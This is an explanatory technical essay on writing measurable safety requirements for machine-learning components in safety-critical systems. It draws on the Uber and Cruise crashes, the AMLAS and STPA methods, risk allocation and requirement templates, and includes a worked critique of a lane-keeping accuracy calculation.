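# Safety requirements for AI components that must be both fast and reliable in critical systems

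## What has to be specified, and why learned components make it hard

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment, such as flight controls, car brakes, ventilators or the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. Engineers now build some of these systems with AI components. An AI component consists of a learned model, such as a neural network that takes a camera image and returns a list of objects, and the processing before and after it. Safety requirements for the component state in checkable terms what it must do, how dependably and how soon. This is difficult because the output must be both correct and on time, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

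### Two crashes

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. Over the next four seconds, the software's label for her switched back and forth between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the record of her previous positions, so it predicted that she was either stationary or moving along the neighbouring lane. It correctly placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late to stop. At 43 mph, the car had about 23 metres left and needed about 27 to stop at 7 m/s², the hardest automated braking Uber allowed.

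Another second then passed without emergency braking. Uber had programmed this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it relied on the human operator to step in, but she was looking down at her phone. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber was describing its own product, but if its claim is true, the sensors had delivered enough information and the delay came from processing it.

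The second crash happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and she landed in the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) describes the sequence, drawing on a partly redacted investigation that Cruise had commissioned. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then about 0.05 seconds later began moving again to pull out of the traffic lane. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact and was programmed to pull over after one, but the woman was under the car, which dragged her 20 feet. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the manoeuvre was meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable state, such as a safe stop, that a vehicle enters when it cannot continue.

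The car had already stopped and requested remote guidance, so it had little reason to move within a twentieth of a second. Moments earlier, though, it had reacted slowly. The pedestrian entered its lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and it took about half a second to command hard braking. Koopman says immediate braking would have narrowly avoided the collision, though he grants that a real system needs some reaction time.

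### The terms

A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. In Tempe, the hazard was a car closing on a person in its lane with too little distance left to stop. A wrong image label can cause a hazard, depending on how the rest of the car uses it, but is not itself a hazard. A safety requirement is a checkable statement of what must hold for a hazard's risk to stay acceptable. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. Engineering can't determine how much risk people will tolerate. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of an aircraft whose tolerable risk differs between commercial and military use.

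Reliability is the probability that a component performs its function correctly for a stated time under stated conditions. Responsiveness means producing a usable output by the deadline, the latest moment at which an output still prevents the hazard. For the Tempe car, braking from 43 mph at Uber's braking limit, the deadline was at least 1.4 seconds before impact, and earlier if we include the time braking force takes to build up.

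In automated driving, the "stated conditions" are called the operational design domain (ODD). Uber's test programme in Tempe allowed speeds up to 45 mph on urban and rural roads but not highways, excluded heavy rain and snow, and set no limit on lighting. The NTSB notes that the system enforced only the mapped route and the operator was responsible for keeping to the other conditions.

An integrity level is a standard's grade for how rigorously engineers must develop a function. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles, has automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D. The National Academies committee places traffic lights at SIL 1 and fly-by-wire flight controls at SIL 4.

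Safety and reliability are different properties. A robotaxi that stops at every shadow will hit very few people, but it is useless as a taxi. It may not even be safe, because a stopped car is dangerous if it blocks a fire engine. In the months before the Cruise crash, San Francisco's emergency responders had filed dozens of complaints about robotaxis blocking roads and incident scenes. Koopman suggests that this criticism may be why Cruise had programmed the immediate pull-over.

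A function can also reliably meet the wrong requirement. The Uber system reported no sensor or system failure on the fatal trip, and its one-second pause worked as designed. Better hardware or fewer software bugs would have made the car carry out the same plan more dependably.

### From hazard to requirement to test

Conventional safety engineering follows the V-model, named for the shape of its diagram. Engineers list the hazards, rate the risk of each, and set a top-level safety goal to address it. They refine the goal into requirements on functions, then on the technical design, and finally on individual pieces of hardware and software. After building the pieces, they test them against the lowest-level requirements, then assemble them and test each larger assembly against the requirements one level up. This process lets an assessor trace a line of code back to the hazard it helps to control.

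Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, went through every software requirement in ISO 26262 to examine what happens to this trail when one of the pieces is a learned model. The standard is based on the principle that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and it does not require developers to measure an error rate and show that it is low enough. It lists 83 methods for achieving that rigour and recommends them more or less strongly depending on the ASIL. The left arm of the V depends on the unstated assumption that somebody has written down completely what each component must do, so that somebody else can check each refinement against the level above.

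Learned models do not meet this condition. Developers choose machine learning for perception because nobody can write the specification. For example, to meet the requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", a program would need conditions that define a pedestrian. An upright figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this rule misses a person in a wheelchair or one half hidden behind a van. Practically every pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, but so are most dustbins. Adding detail does not help much, because "leg" and "torso" are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian".

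So developers use labelled examples in place of the missing written specification. Salay and Czarnecki object that a training set covers only the inputs it contains, whereas a specification covers a potentially infinite set. Training sets also often contain few dangerous situations, because these are rare on the road. Seven years later, the National Academies committee treats the training examples as the learned component's specification and concludes that it will always be incomplete. Safety then depends on the assumption of smoothness, which is that the model's answer for an input between training examples should lie between the answers to those examples. Some learning algorithms have trouble meeting this assumption.

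Salay and Czarnecki also estimated what share of the standard's verification and testing methods still apply when no specification exists, counting a "highly recommended" method twice as much as a "recommended" one. For software whose inner workings a person can read, about half remained in each group (0.50 for verification, 0.52 for testing). With a specification but an unreadable model, such as a deep neural network, verification fell to 0.26 while testing stayed at 0.97. By this measure, testing depends much more on having a specification than on being able to read the model. The scores rest on Salay and Czarnecki's judgement of which methods apply, and they do not measure accidents.

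Their remedy starts with a check: before using machine learning for a safety requirement, a team should ask whether ordinary programming can meet it. For example, "detect obstacles within 10 metres" can be specified precisely, and lidar or radar with conventional signal processing can meet it. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so this broader requirement is enough to avoid hitting people, except where the car must know which of two obstacles is the person.

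For what remains, they ask for two documents. The first sets requirements on the training and test data, and the second is the strongest partial specification the team can write. A partial specification narrows the permitted outputs without fixing a single one. For a model F, it is usually written as a precondition on the input x and a postcondition on the pair (x, F(x)) that must hold whenever the precondition does. Another useful form is the invariant, F(g(x)) = F(x), where g is a change that should not affect the output, such as shifting the picture one pixel to the right. These rules also apply to inputs outside the collected data, and a separate check can apply them while the system is running.

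### Why "95% accuracy" is not a safety requirement

Machine-learning teams usually state a model's quality as a score on a test set. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, 5% error counts as excellent, and the National Academies committee compares this with failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for critical subsystems. The two rates are only loosely comparable because errors per image are not subsystem failures, and a model that classifies ten camera images a second can get one wrong without causing harm. The main problem with the error percentage is that it includes none of the factors that determine whether an error causes harm.

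Models with the same overall accuracy can make very different errors. If 50 of 1,000 test scenes contain a pedestrian, a model that never reports one is 95% accurate. If nine tenths of the test images show daylight, a model that is 98% accurate by day and 68% accurate by night also averages 95%. The order of the errors matters as much. At ten frames a second, a 5% error rate means 30 wrong frames a minute. A tracking program can bridge isolated wrong frames, but 30 in a row last three seconds, during which a car at 44 mph travels about 60 metres.

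Tests of single frames are weakest at checking consistency over time. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with six leading video models on road scenes. There were 41 possible labels and 243 written rules about which labels may go together. Whatever the confidence threshold, at least 89% of the predictions broke at least one rule. One model labelled a traffic light red and, in the next frame, both red and green. Many of the rules have no direct bearing on safety, and some of the training labels broke them too, so 89% is not a rate of dangerous errors. The result does show that models trained only to score well learn little of what people take for granted.

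The same authors found the pattern in medicine, where a patient's risk of developing diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than the risk within five. They trained separate models for each horizon from one to ten years on data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. For over 99% of patients, the neural networks and one other model type predicted a risk that fell at some point as the horizon lengthened. For logistic regression and random forests, the share was around 20%. The random forests broke the rule least often but had the lowest score on the usual performance measure at five years, so selecting by that score would have ruled out the model type that best met the requirement.

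An offline test marks an answer right or wrong regardless of when it arrives, so its score does not reflect lateness. If someone had scored the software in the Tempe crash frame by frame, a classification of "bicycle" 1.2 seconds before impact would have counted much the same as one 5.6 seconds before.

### From 2018 to 2025

In their 2018 assessment, Salay and Czarnecki treated the gap as something to fix within an existing standard. They also set timing aside, assigning support for real-time operation to the software platform that runs the model, not to the model itself. Research on requirements for machine learning grew in the following years, but it focused mainly on other topics. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 163 papers and classified 38 under quality, security, ethics and assessment, and nine under identifying and documenting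 requirements.

In *Requirements and software engineering for automotive perception systems*, an interview study with 19 practitioners at five companies, participants also had difficulty specifying requirements up front and often worked from driving scenarios and operational design domains (ODDs) instead. Relying on data to define the requirements shifts the problem to the people who label the data. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), a study of annotation for automotive perception, traces how flaws in the labelling instructions affect the finished system.

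By 2025 the National Academies committee no longer thought that repairing the old process would be enough. It proposes to divide the operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios and to specify, for each scenario and each learned component, how much training data the component needs and in which dimensions the data must vary. Limits on error rates can then be strictest where errors do the most harm. A separate team should write its own data requirements for testing. Components should report how uncertain they are, and these estimates should be calibrated, so that 99% of the predictions given a probability of 0.99 turn out true. The committee also found that these measures have a limit, because a detector for unfamiliar objects is only as good as the guess about which unfamiliar objects will appear, and nobody can check that guess before the system is in use.

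The National Academies committee traces the problem to two professions that have different methods, standards and cultures and rarely talk to each other. It calls for a new engineering discipline that draws on both. In its research agenda, the committee says that machine-learning research still mostly evaluates single models, usually for accuracy alone, and that evaluations should also cover computational performance, among other qualities. This understates the importance of computational performance, given that fractions of a second were decisive in both crashes.

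Engineers start with a hazard and trace it down to the AI component. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, provides a procedure for this. They then write the resulting requirement so that they can check it by measurement, and state the operating conditions and how much variation in them the component must tolerate. The physical situation determines the deadline, which they need before they can judge whether a model is fast enough and how much accuracy they lose for that speed. Because the component will still sometimes fail, they also specify reduced operation and the handover to a simpler backup. Next they carry out proofs and tests, then prepare the safety argument that standards require. After release, they make sure the requirements continue to hold as roads, patients and software versions change.

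## From a system hazard to a requirement on the AI component

Engineers derive a requirement on an AI component by identifying what can go wrong with the whole system and tracing how a model error could cause it. They then decide how often it can be allowed to happen, choose an architecture and divide the permitted risk among its parts. This gives them an integrity level for the component and a list of what it must achieve.

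*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers the later part of this path and divides the work into six stages. The method, written at the University of York, is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release.

| Stage | What engineers need | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the operating environment, the system and the component | Safety requirements allocated to the component |
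| 2. Safety requirements | The allocated requirements | Requirements on the model; results of validating them |
| 3. Data management | Requirements on the model | Data requirements and their justification; separate data for development, internal tests and verification |
| 4. Model learning | Requirements on the model; development and internal test data | A trained model |
| 5. Model verification | The model; verification data | Evidence of how it performs on new inputs |
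| 6. Deployment | The verified model; system safety requirements | The integrated component; results of testing it |

Each stage also produces part of the safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. Teams repeat stages as they learn more. For example, if the model misses pedestrians in fog during verification, they may have to collect more data or reconsider the requirement.

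Much of the difficulty lies in the first input to AMLAS, the system safety requirements. Somebody else has already derived them, and the safety argument explicitly assumes they are correct. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the method, keeps this assumption. If it is false, a team can follow every stage and still end up with a sound argument for the wrong requirement.

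York's companion method, SACE, covers the whole system. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) describes how engineers using SACE define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios and set out a concept of safe operation. They then pass requirements down through the design one level at a time and justify each step.

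### Finding the unsafe command

Many hazard analyses start with a list of parts that can break. Such a list would have helped little in Tempe, where the Uber system reported no failure. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT, starts from commands. Its premise is that accidents can result from unsafe or missing commands as well as from broken components (summarised in Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*).

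The analyst draws the system as a set of control loops. In each loop a controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. For every command, the analyst looks for circumstances in which it would be hazardous

- not to give it;
- to give it;
- to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- to stop it too soon or continue it for too long.

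Half of the items on this list concern timing. In Tempe, the braking command came too late. In San Francisco, the pull-over command was hazardous from the start and then continued for too long. A car approaching a stop sign will stop beyond the line if it brakes too late, or roll into the junction if it releases the brakes too early.

The next step is to identify which outputs of the AI component could lead to each unsafe command. Paterson and colleagues do this for a detector that draws boxes around objects in a camera image and then labels each box. If the detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter the junction at speed. If it mistakes an advertising board for a stop sign, the car may brake suddenly and be hit from behind. If it gets the position of a real sign wrong, the car may stop on a motorway for a sign that applies only to the exit lane.

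These errors differ in severity. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 70 does more harm than reading it as 30. The stop-sign analysis covers only wrong outputs, but late outputs also belong in the chain, because an output that arrives too late can lead to the same unsafe command as one that never arrives.

### From tolerable misses to a share of frames

Somebody must then decide how many failures are acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues name three sources for this decision: the performance of an existing system, existing safety standards, and the views of experts and users. For the stop sign, Paterson and colleagues suggest comparing the car with a careful and competent human driver, which gives an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing this number by the number of signs the car will pass in that distance gives the acceptable chance of missing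 any one sign. The detector sees each sign in many frames, so the last step is to calculate how many of those frames it must get right.

Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements on the component:

- SR1: it detects any stop sign on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: the probability of reporting a sign that does not exist is below 1% in each frame.
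- SR3: it places signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The source of SR1 lists the factors behind it but not the figures, so this example tests it with invented ones. Suppose a car meets 500 stop signs in 1,000 miles and is allowed to miss one, a rate of 0.2%. At 30 mph it covers the last 80 metres before a sign in six seconds, which is 60 frames at ten frames a second. A detector that is right in 95% of frames misses three of the 60 on average. If the misses are scattered, the planning software still has plenty of detections to act on.

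Misses may also cluster, because a sign half hidden by a branch is hard to see in every frame. A detector could miss one sign in 20 from start to finish, find all the others in every frame, and still be right in 95% of frames overall. A car using it would miss 25 signs in 1,000 miles, 25 times the permitted number. SR1 does not specify whether the 95% applies to each sign or to all frames together, and only the first reading excludes this detector.

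SR2 also depends on the rest of the car. At ten frames a second, a 1% chance per frame allows one false detection of a stop sign every ten seconds on average. This is tolerable only if the planning software waits for several detections before it brakes, but the car may need that time to stop for a real sign.

In the second stage of AMLAS, engineers turn requirements on the component into requirements on the model, and they can easily lose part of the original requirement in doing so. Hawkins and colleagues start with a component that must identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. One of their model requirements is that every box the model draws be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian, which a model that draws no boxes would meet. Another is an accuracy of at least 0.93 in identifying whether a person is present, but the same model could meet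 that too if people are rare in the test images.

For the stop sign, Paterson and colleagues combine the three requirements into one score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The score reflects how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are right and how well its boxes match the true ones. A detector can therefore make up for more misses with fewer false reports. Paterson and colleagues ask for a justification that 0.90 satisfies all three requirements, including a calculation of real distances from the images. The detector must also reach this score in rain, fog and glare, and for damaged or partly hidden signs.

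Teams can validate such a translation through expert review or simulation. In a simulation, they build a system that meets the model requirements and observe what happens. The most informative test uses the worst detector the requirements permit, such as one that misses every twentieth sign completely.

The next step is to set requirements for the data, which must be relevant to the system's surroundings, complete, accurate and balanced. If the car must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, the labelling instructions must specify which part of the body counts as the position, such as the part nearest the road. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure as an example of poor balance, because 93.6% of its training data came from men.

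Work at this level can reveal hazards or assumptions that the system analysis overlooked. In *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022) therefore want teams to record the reason for each newly derived requirement and send it back to the system safety assessment. They also propose checking that every requirement allocated to the component has a matching requirement on the model, the data or both.

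### How the architecture changes the requirement

Before engineers can allocate a requirement to the AI component, they need to know what else could prevent the hazard if the component fails. In cancer screening, the acceptable error rates depend on how closely an independent clinician checks the output. The requirement on a learned obstacle detector can be weaker if a conventional sensor also detects the obstacle.

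Flehmig and colleagues designed a system for hydrogen bunkering, the transfer of hydrogen to a ship's fuel tank, in this case from the shore. Hydrogen that leaks into an enclosed space can burn once it makes up about 4% of the air, the lower flammability limit. At this limit, conventional sensors and logic shut the transfer down automatically. Because a shutdown is costly and disruptive, the system also has an AI component to warn operators earlier.

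During the first ten seconds of a leak, seven small neural networks estimate the leak rate from the readings of 29 sensors. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns an uncertainty with every prediction, then forecasts how the gas will spread. The forecast takes seconds, whereas a detailed physical simulation takes hours. When the forecast approaches the limit, the display shows recommended measures, such as slowing the transfer or turning on ventilation, and an operator decides what to do.

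An example with invented numbers shows what this division of work means for the AI component. Suppose a leak large enough to reach the limit occurs once in five years, and the company accepts that the shutdown will fail during such a leak once in 10,000 years. The shutdown may then fail in at most one of every 2,000 such leaks (0.0001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0005). IEC 61508 places this failure probability at SIL 3, the second-highest integrity level, for functions that seldom have to act.

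If the AI component alone triggered the shutdown, it would have to meet this figure. To demonstrate that with 95% confidence, engineers would have to test it on about 6,000 representative leaks without a miss. Flehmig and colleagues had data from 32 tests in a 5.8-metre channel, ten of them computer simulations. In their design, the conventional shutdown must meet the figure by itself. The AI component must not interfere with it, must show how uncertain each forecast is, and must warn operators while they still have time to act.

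The measured accuracy supports this choice. When the forecast relied on the estimated leak rate, its average error was 2.5 percentage points of hydrogen concentration, which is large compared with the 4% limit. Many test readings were well above the limit, so the error near 4% may be smaller. However, the networks severely underestimated leaks above one gram per second, which makes the forecast too low for the worst leaks. Flehmig and colleagues call the system a proof of concept.

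### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, provides terms for these choices. As Flehmig and colleagues describe it, engineers classify an AI system by usage level and technology class. The six usage levels describe the AI's role, from A1, where it makes automatic decisions inside a safety system, to D, where the AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it because the design separates the two and controls the AI's behaviour. The technology class describes how far engineers can develop and review the AI with existing safety standards: fully in class I, partly in class II and not at all in class III.

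A neural network that triggered the hydrogen shutdown would be at level A1, and the engineers would have to show how existing standards could cover it. At level D, they can use conventional risk reduction even if the model is hard to review. For AI that needs more protection around it, the report suggests a conventional backup, limits on the permitted outputs, or several models with voting on their outputs. The report is guidance, not a standard, and ISO and IEC are still working on a technical specification, TS 22440.

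Flehmig and colleagues place their system at level D by their own reading of the report. The argument for this is that the automatic shutdown works whatever the AI component displays. But operators can also trigger the shutdown by hand, and they may wait because of a reassuring forecast. Hawkins and colleagues list this tendency to trust a machine too readily, known as automation bias, among the things engineers must consider when they allocate requirements. The separation therefore holds only for the automatic shutdown. If the safety assessment relies on operators to shut down early, it has to account for the AI component's influence on them.

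### Dividing the risk budget

When several parts contribute to a hazard, engineers give each a share of the permitted failure rate. For example, *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives perception in a lane-centring system 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ of the 10⁻⁸ failures per hour allowed for the vehicle.

If the failure of any one part is enough to cause the hazard, the shares add up. The probability that at least one part fails is never more than the sum of the individual probabilities, even when the failures are related, so the sum is a safe upper bound. But the hazard can still occur when no part counts as having failed. If mist covers a camera lens, for example, the camera still delivers images on time, and the detector still meets the figure that its team measured on clear images. Neither team would count a failure, but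 the car fails to detect the pedestrian.

If one part backs up another, the hazard occurs only when both fail, so engineers multiply their probabilities of failure. This is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose the hydrogen designers let the AI component trigger the shutdown alongside a conventional system that misses one leak in 100. If the two missed leaks independently, an AI component that misses one in 20 would be enough, because 1/100 × 1/20 gives the required 1/2,000.

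However, the AI component in this design receives copies of the readings from the shutdown system's sensors. Suppose those sensors fail to register one leak in 1,000, and that both systems' miss rates already include these cases. Both systems miss those leaks, so their combined miss rate is about 1.4 in 1,000, nearly three times the limit. Even with a perfect model, the combined rate would be one in 1,000, twice the limit.

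Flehmig and colleagues do not count the AI component towards the shutdown's reliability, so the shared sensors do not undermine their design. The shared sensors would become a problem if a later project treated the early warning as an independent layer of protection.

Safety standards for conventional systems already account for failures that affect both of two redundant channels. IEC 61508 includes a method for estimating what share of failures will do so. ISO 26262 lets engineers split a requirement at ASIL D, its highest level, into two at ASIL B if the elements that implement them are sufficiently independent. Two learned models with separate sensors may still not be independent, because both may miss an overturned lorry if neither model's training data contained one. Engineers would have to measure how often the two models fail in the same situation, but they have the least data on dangerous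 situations.

### What the published methods leave open

Shahbeigi and Hawkins surveyed the literature on deriving safety requirements for learned components. They concluded that neither AMLAS nor SACE gives detailed guidance on structuring these requirements, judging whether they are good enough, or tracing them back to the system. Hawkins led the work on AMLAS, so the criticism of AMLAS comes partly from inside the project.

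The survey found few concrete proposals for tracing requirements. One team linked six modelling techniques, including STPA, in a matrix but did not explain why the linked elements belonged together. Another proposed replacing low-level software requirements with training datasets, network designs and training settings, but the survey found too little detail to judge whether this would work. Recording in a matrix that SR1 led to a score of 0.90 does not show that 0.90 is sufficient. Shahbeigi and Hawkins suggest adding a "satisfaction argument" to each link to explain why meeting the lower requirement also meets the higher one.

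The survey also found no agreed definition of robustness. A model with high recall finds a large share of the real objects, but this does not translate directly into safety because the consequences of a miss depend on where it happens.

Response time is easy to overlook between the stages of AMLAS. The second stage concerns only the model, which has no response time until it runs on particular hardware. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can test real-time targets meaningfully only on the integrated component. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from aviation, rail and the car industry, leaves out implementation issues, including the predictability of end-to-end response times.

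Engineers therefore need to write the deadline as a separate requirement in the first stage and keep it until they test the finished component. SR1 to SR3 contain no deadline, so a stop-sign detector could meet all three in offline tests while running two seconds behind the camera. At 30 mph, the car would travel 27 metres in that time.

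## Writing requirements that can be measured: a lane-keeping example

The stop-sign requirement SR1 had two possible readings and no deadline. Requirements engineers use sentence templates to avoid such gaps. A template has a fixed set of fields, so the writer can see what is missing when one is empty. Shahbeigi and colleagues propose a template for AI components in their lane-centring study and use it to derive an accuracy figure for the model from a failure rate for the whole car. Their example system uses a camera to find the lane markings on a US highway and steers the car to stay between them.

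### Three ways to write one requirement

The simplest of the three templates is EARS, which Mavin and colleagues published in 2009 in *Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS)*. They wanted to make everyday language more precise without using diagrams or formulas, which somebody would have to translate. Glinz's lecture notes, *Requirements Engineering I*, list the keywords: "when" introduces an event, "while" a state, "if ... then" an unwanted situation and "where" an optional feature. A requirement without a keyword always applies.

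In EARS, the lane requirement is roughly "When lane markings are visible, the lane detector shall output their positions to the lane tracker." The tracker combines detections over time to estimate how far the car is from the centre of the lane. A detector could meet this requirement while placing every marking two metres too far to the left or responding ten seconds late. Shahbeigi and colleagues conclude that templates like EARS cannot express limits on error, which is slightly too strong. One of the examples in Glinz's notes requires an engine's fuel flow to stay above a stated value, and a writer could add a probability in the same way, but EARS has no field to remind the writer to do so.

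FRET, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center, translates each requirement sentence into a formula that other software can check. The formula is in temporal logic, a notation for how conditions follow one another over time. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET* (Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues) describes six fields in each sentence: scope (the mode of operation), condition, component, the word "shall", timing and response. The response must be an expression that is true or false at any moment, such as "lateral error ≤ 0.66 m". FRET also simulates the requirement, so the writer can change the input signals and see when the requirement holds.

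NASA's timing words include "always", "never", "within", "for" and "until". If the writer leaves the timing field empty, FRET defaults to "eventually", so an output satisfies the requirement however late it arrives. A lane detector could then meet its requirement with a correct answer that arrives after the car has left the lane.

Shahbeigi and colleagues extend the FRET template, which they describe as designed for deterministic components. That description became outdated in December 2025, two months after their conference, when *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) added a probability field to FRET. The probability field required a different logic, because the older formulas are true or false for a single sequence of events, while a probability concerns all possible sequences. Its developers also had to avoid vacuous satisfaction,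 in which a requirement counts as met only because its condition never occurs.

The extended template also appears in *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a study of a robot that helps people dress. An engineer could use the template to write a requirement on the car's perception roughly like this: "In lane-centring mode, perception shall with probability at least 1 − 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ for 3,600 seconds satisfy bad_frames ≤ 143." The engineer would define bad_frames as a counter of consecutive frames in which the lateral error exceeds 0.66 m.

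The York syntax has separate fields for most of these elements. An engineer could fill them in as follows:

- context: on a dry motorway in daylight
- condition: when lane markings are visible
- metric: the error in lateral position
- relation: shall not exceed
- acceptance criterion: 0.66 m
- number of inputs: for more than 143 consecutive frames
- probability of failure: with a probability above a stated limit
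- confidence: at a stated level of confidence

The last field, confidence, is the least clear. Shahbeigi and colleagues explain it both as how often the condition must hold, such as 90% of the time, and as the uncertainty of the requirement itself, and they leave the details to a follow-up. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) separates the two ideas. The probability target limits how often the component may violate safety, and the confidence level indicates how strongly the evidence must support the claim that the component meets this target. For example, about 300 independent test runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1%. At the 99.99% confidence the paper suggests, the same claim needs about 920 such runs.

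| What the engineer wants to state | EARS | FRET | York syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the requirement applies | Keyword clause | Scope and condition | Context and condition |
| Limit on a measured quantity | If the writer adds it | True-or-false expression in the response | Metric, relation and acceptance criterion |
| Deadline | If the writer adds it | Timing field; "eventually" if empty | No separate field; response time can be the metric |
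| Limit on a run of errors | If the writer adds it | With a counter that the engineer defines | Number of inputs |
| Probability | If the writer adds it | Separate field since 2025 | Separate field |
| Confidence in the evidence | If the writer adds it | No field | Separate field, not yet clearly defined |
| Translation into logic | Only with additional tools | Built in | None published with the syntax |

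The York fields are the better checklist for an AI component, and FRET is better for showing what a sentence means. Neither provides the numbers the engineer has to enter.

### From failures per hour to consecutive frames

The car in the study is 1.8 metres wide and travels at a constant 31 m/s, about 70 mph, in lanes 3.7 metres wide. It must stay within the safe drivable area in all conditions of its ODD, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Whether anyone can demonstrate such a low rate before release is a separate problem. Perception receives 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ of this budget and two requirements:

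- The error in the car's estimated lateral position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames.
- When the tracker has no current detections, it must not extrapolate from earlier ones for more than 0.94 seconds.

A car in the middle of its lane has 0.95 metres of space on each side, so an error of 0.66 metres leaves 0.29 metres. Shahbeigi and colleagues say they derived the 0.66 metres from the safe drivable area, but they don't show the calculation or explain the 0.94 seconds. The 0.94 seconds equals the time a car needs to move 0.66 metres sideways and stop drifting at the study's maximum acceleration of 3 m/s² (2 × √(0.66/3) = 0.94), though they may have found it another way.

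One limit is in frames and the other in seconds. A requirement further down the chain converts the 0.94 seconds into 94 consecutive inputs, which implies a camera that takes 100 frames a second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, and the car travels 44 metres in that time. If a later version of the car had a camera that took 30 frames a second, the same 143 frames would last 4.8 seconds and the car would travel 148 metres. Engineers should therefore write such limits in seconds or state the frame rate next to them.

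In their requirements for the lane detector, Shahbeigi and colleagues consider four errors: missing a marking, reporting one where there is none, mistaking something farther away than the real marking for it, and mistaking something closer for it. They regard misses, invented markings and false markings that are too close as the most dangerous, because these can steer the car out of its lane. They also set a minimum marking length of 30 centimetres to exclude debris and worn fragments of paint.

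The detector's requirements also limit how long errors may last. The tracker can compensate for isolated wrong frames, but the causes of real failures tend to persist. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) identifies faded markings, low contrast and sharp curves as dominant factors in lane-keeping failures, and a faded marking can stay in view for hundreds of frames as the car drives past it.

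### Checking the accuracy requirement

Developers need a score they can measure on test images, so the study converts its limit on runs of errors into a minimum accuracy. It requires the probability of failure over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and it assumes that errors make further errors more likely, with an amplification factor of 1.05. From these figures it concludes that at most 2.7% of frames may be wrong, so accuracy must be at least 97.3%.

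Shahbeigi and colleagues give the inputs and the result but not the formula. The following reconstruction and checks are independent arithmetic, not theirs. Suppose the probability of an error is p in the first frame, 1.05p in the second, 1.05²p in the third, and so on. The probability that all 143 frames are wrong is then

p¹⁴³ × 1.05^(0+1+...+142) = p¹⁴³ × 1.05^10,153.

Setting this equal to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ gives p = 0.027, so the study very probably used this formula.

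However, the formula produces impossible probabilities. With p = 0.027, the probability of an error passes 1 after about 74 frames and reaches about 28 in the last frame. If we cap the probability at 1, so that after a long enough run the next frame is certain to be wrong, the limit on p rises from 0.027 to about 0.24, which would allow the model to get almost a quarter of its frames wrong.

The result also depends heavily on the factor of 1.05, which the study assumes rather than measures. With the cap in place, a factor of 1.02 gives a limit of 0.40 and a factor of 1.10 gives 0.14. If errors in different frames were independent, the limit would be 0.86, so a detector that was wrong in six out of seven frames would pass.

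The units also don't match, because the budget for perception is per hour but the study applies the 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 143 frames. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) includes the step that would connect them, which relates the hourly limit to how often the system calls on the component. At 100 frames a second, an hour contains about 2,500 separate stretches of 143 frames. If each has a failure probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the total is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than 300 times the budget.

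Correcting this would change the study's limit only from 0.027 to 0.026, because the formula raises p to the 143rd power. More worryingly, for the same reason, a tiny error in the measured accuracy greatly changes the calculated failure probability.

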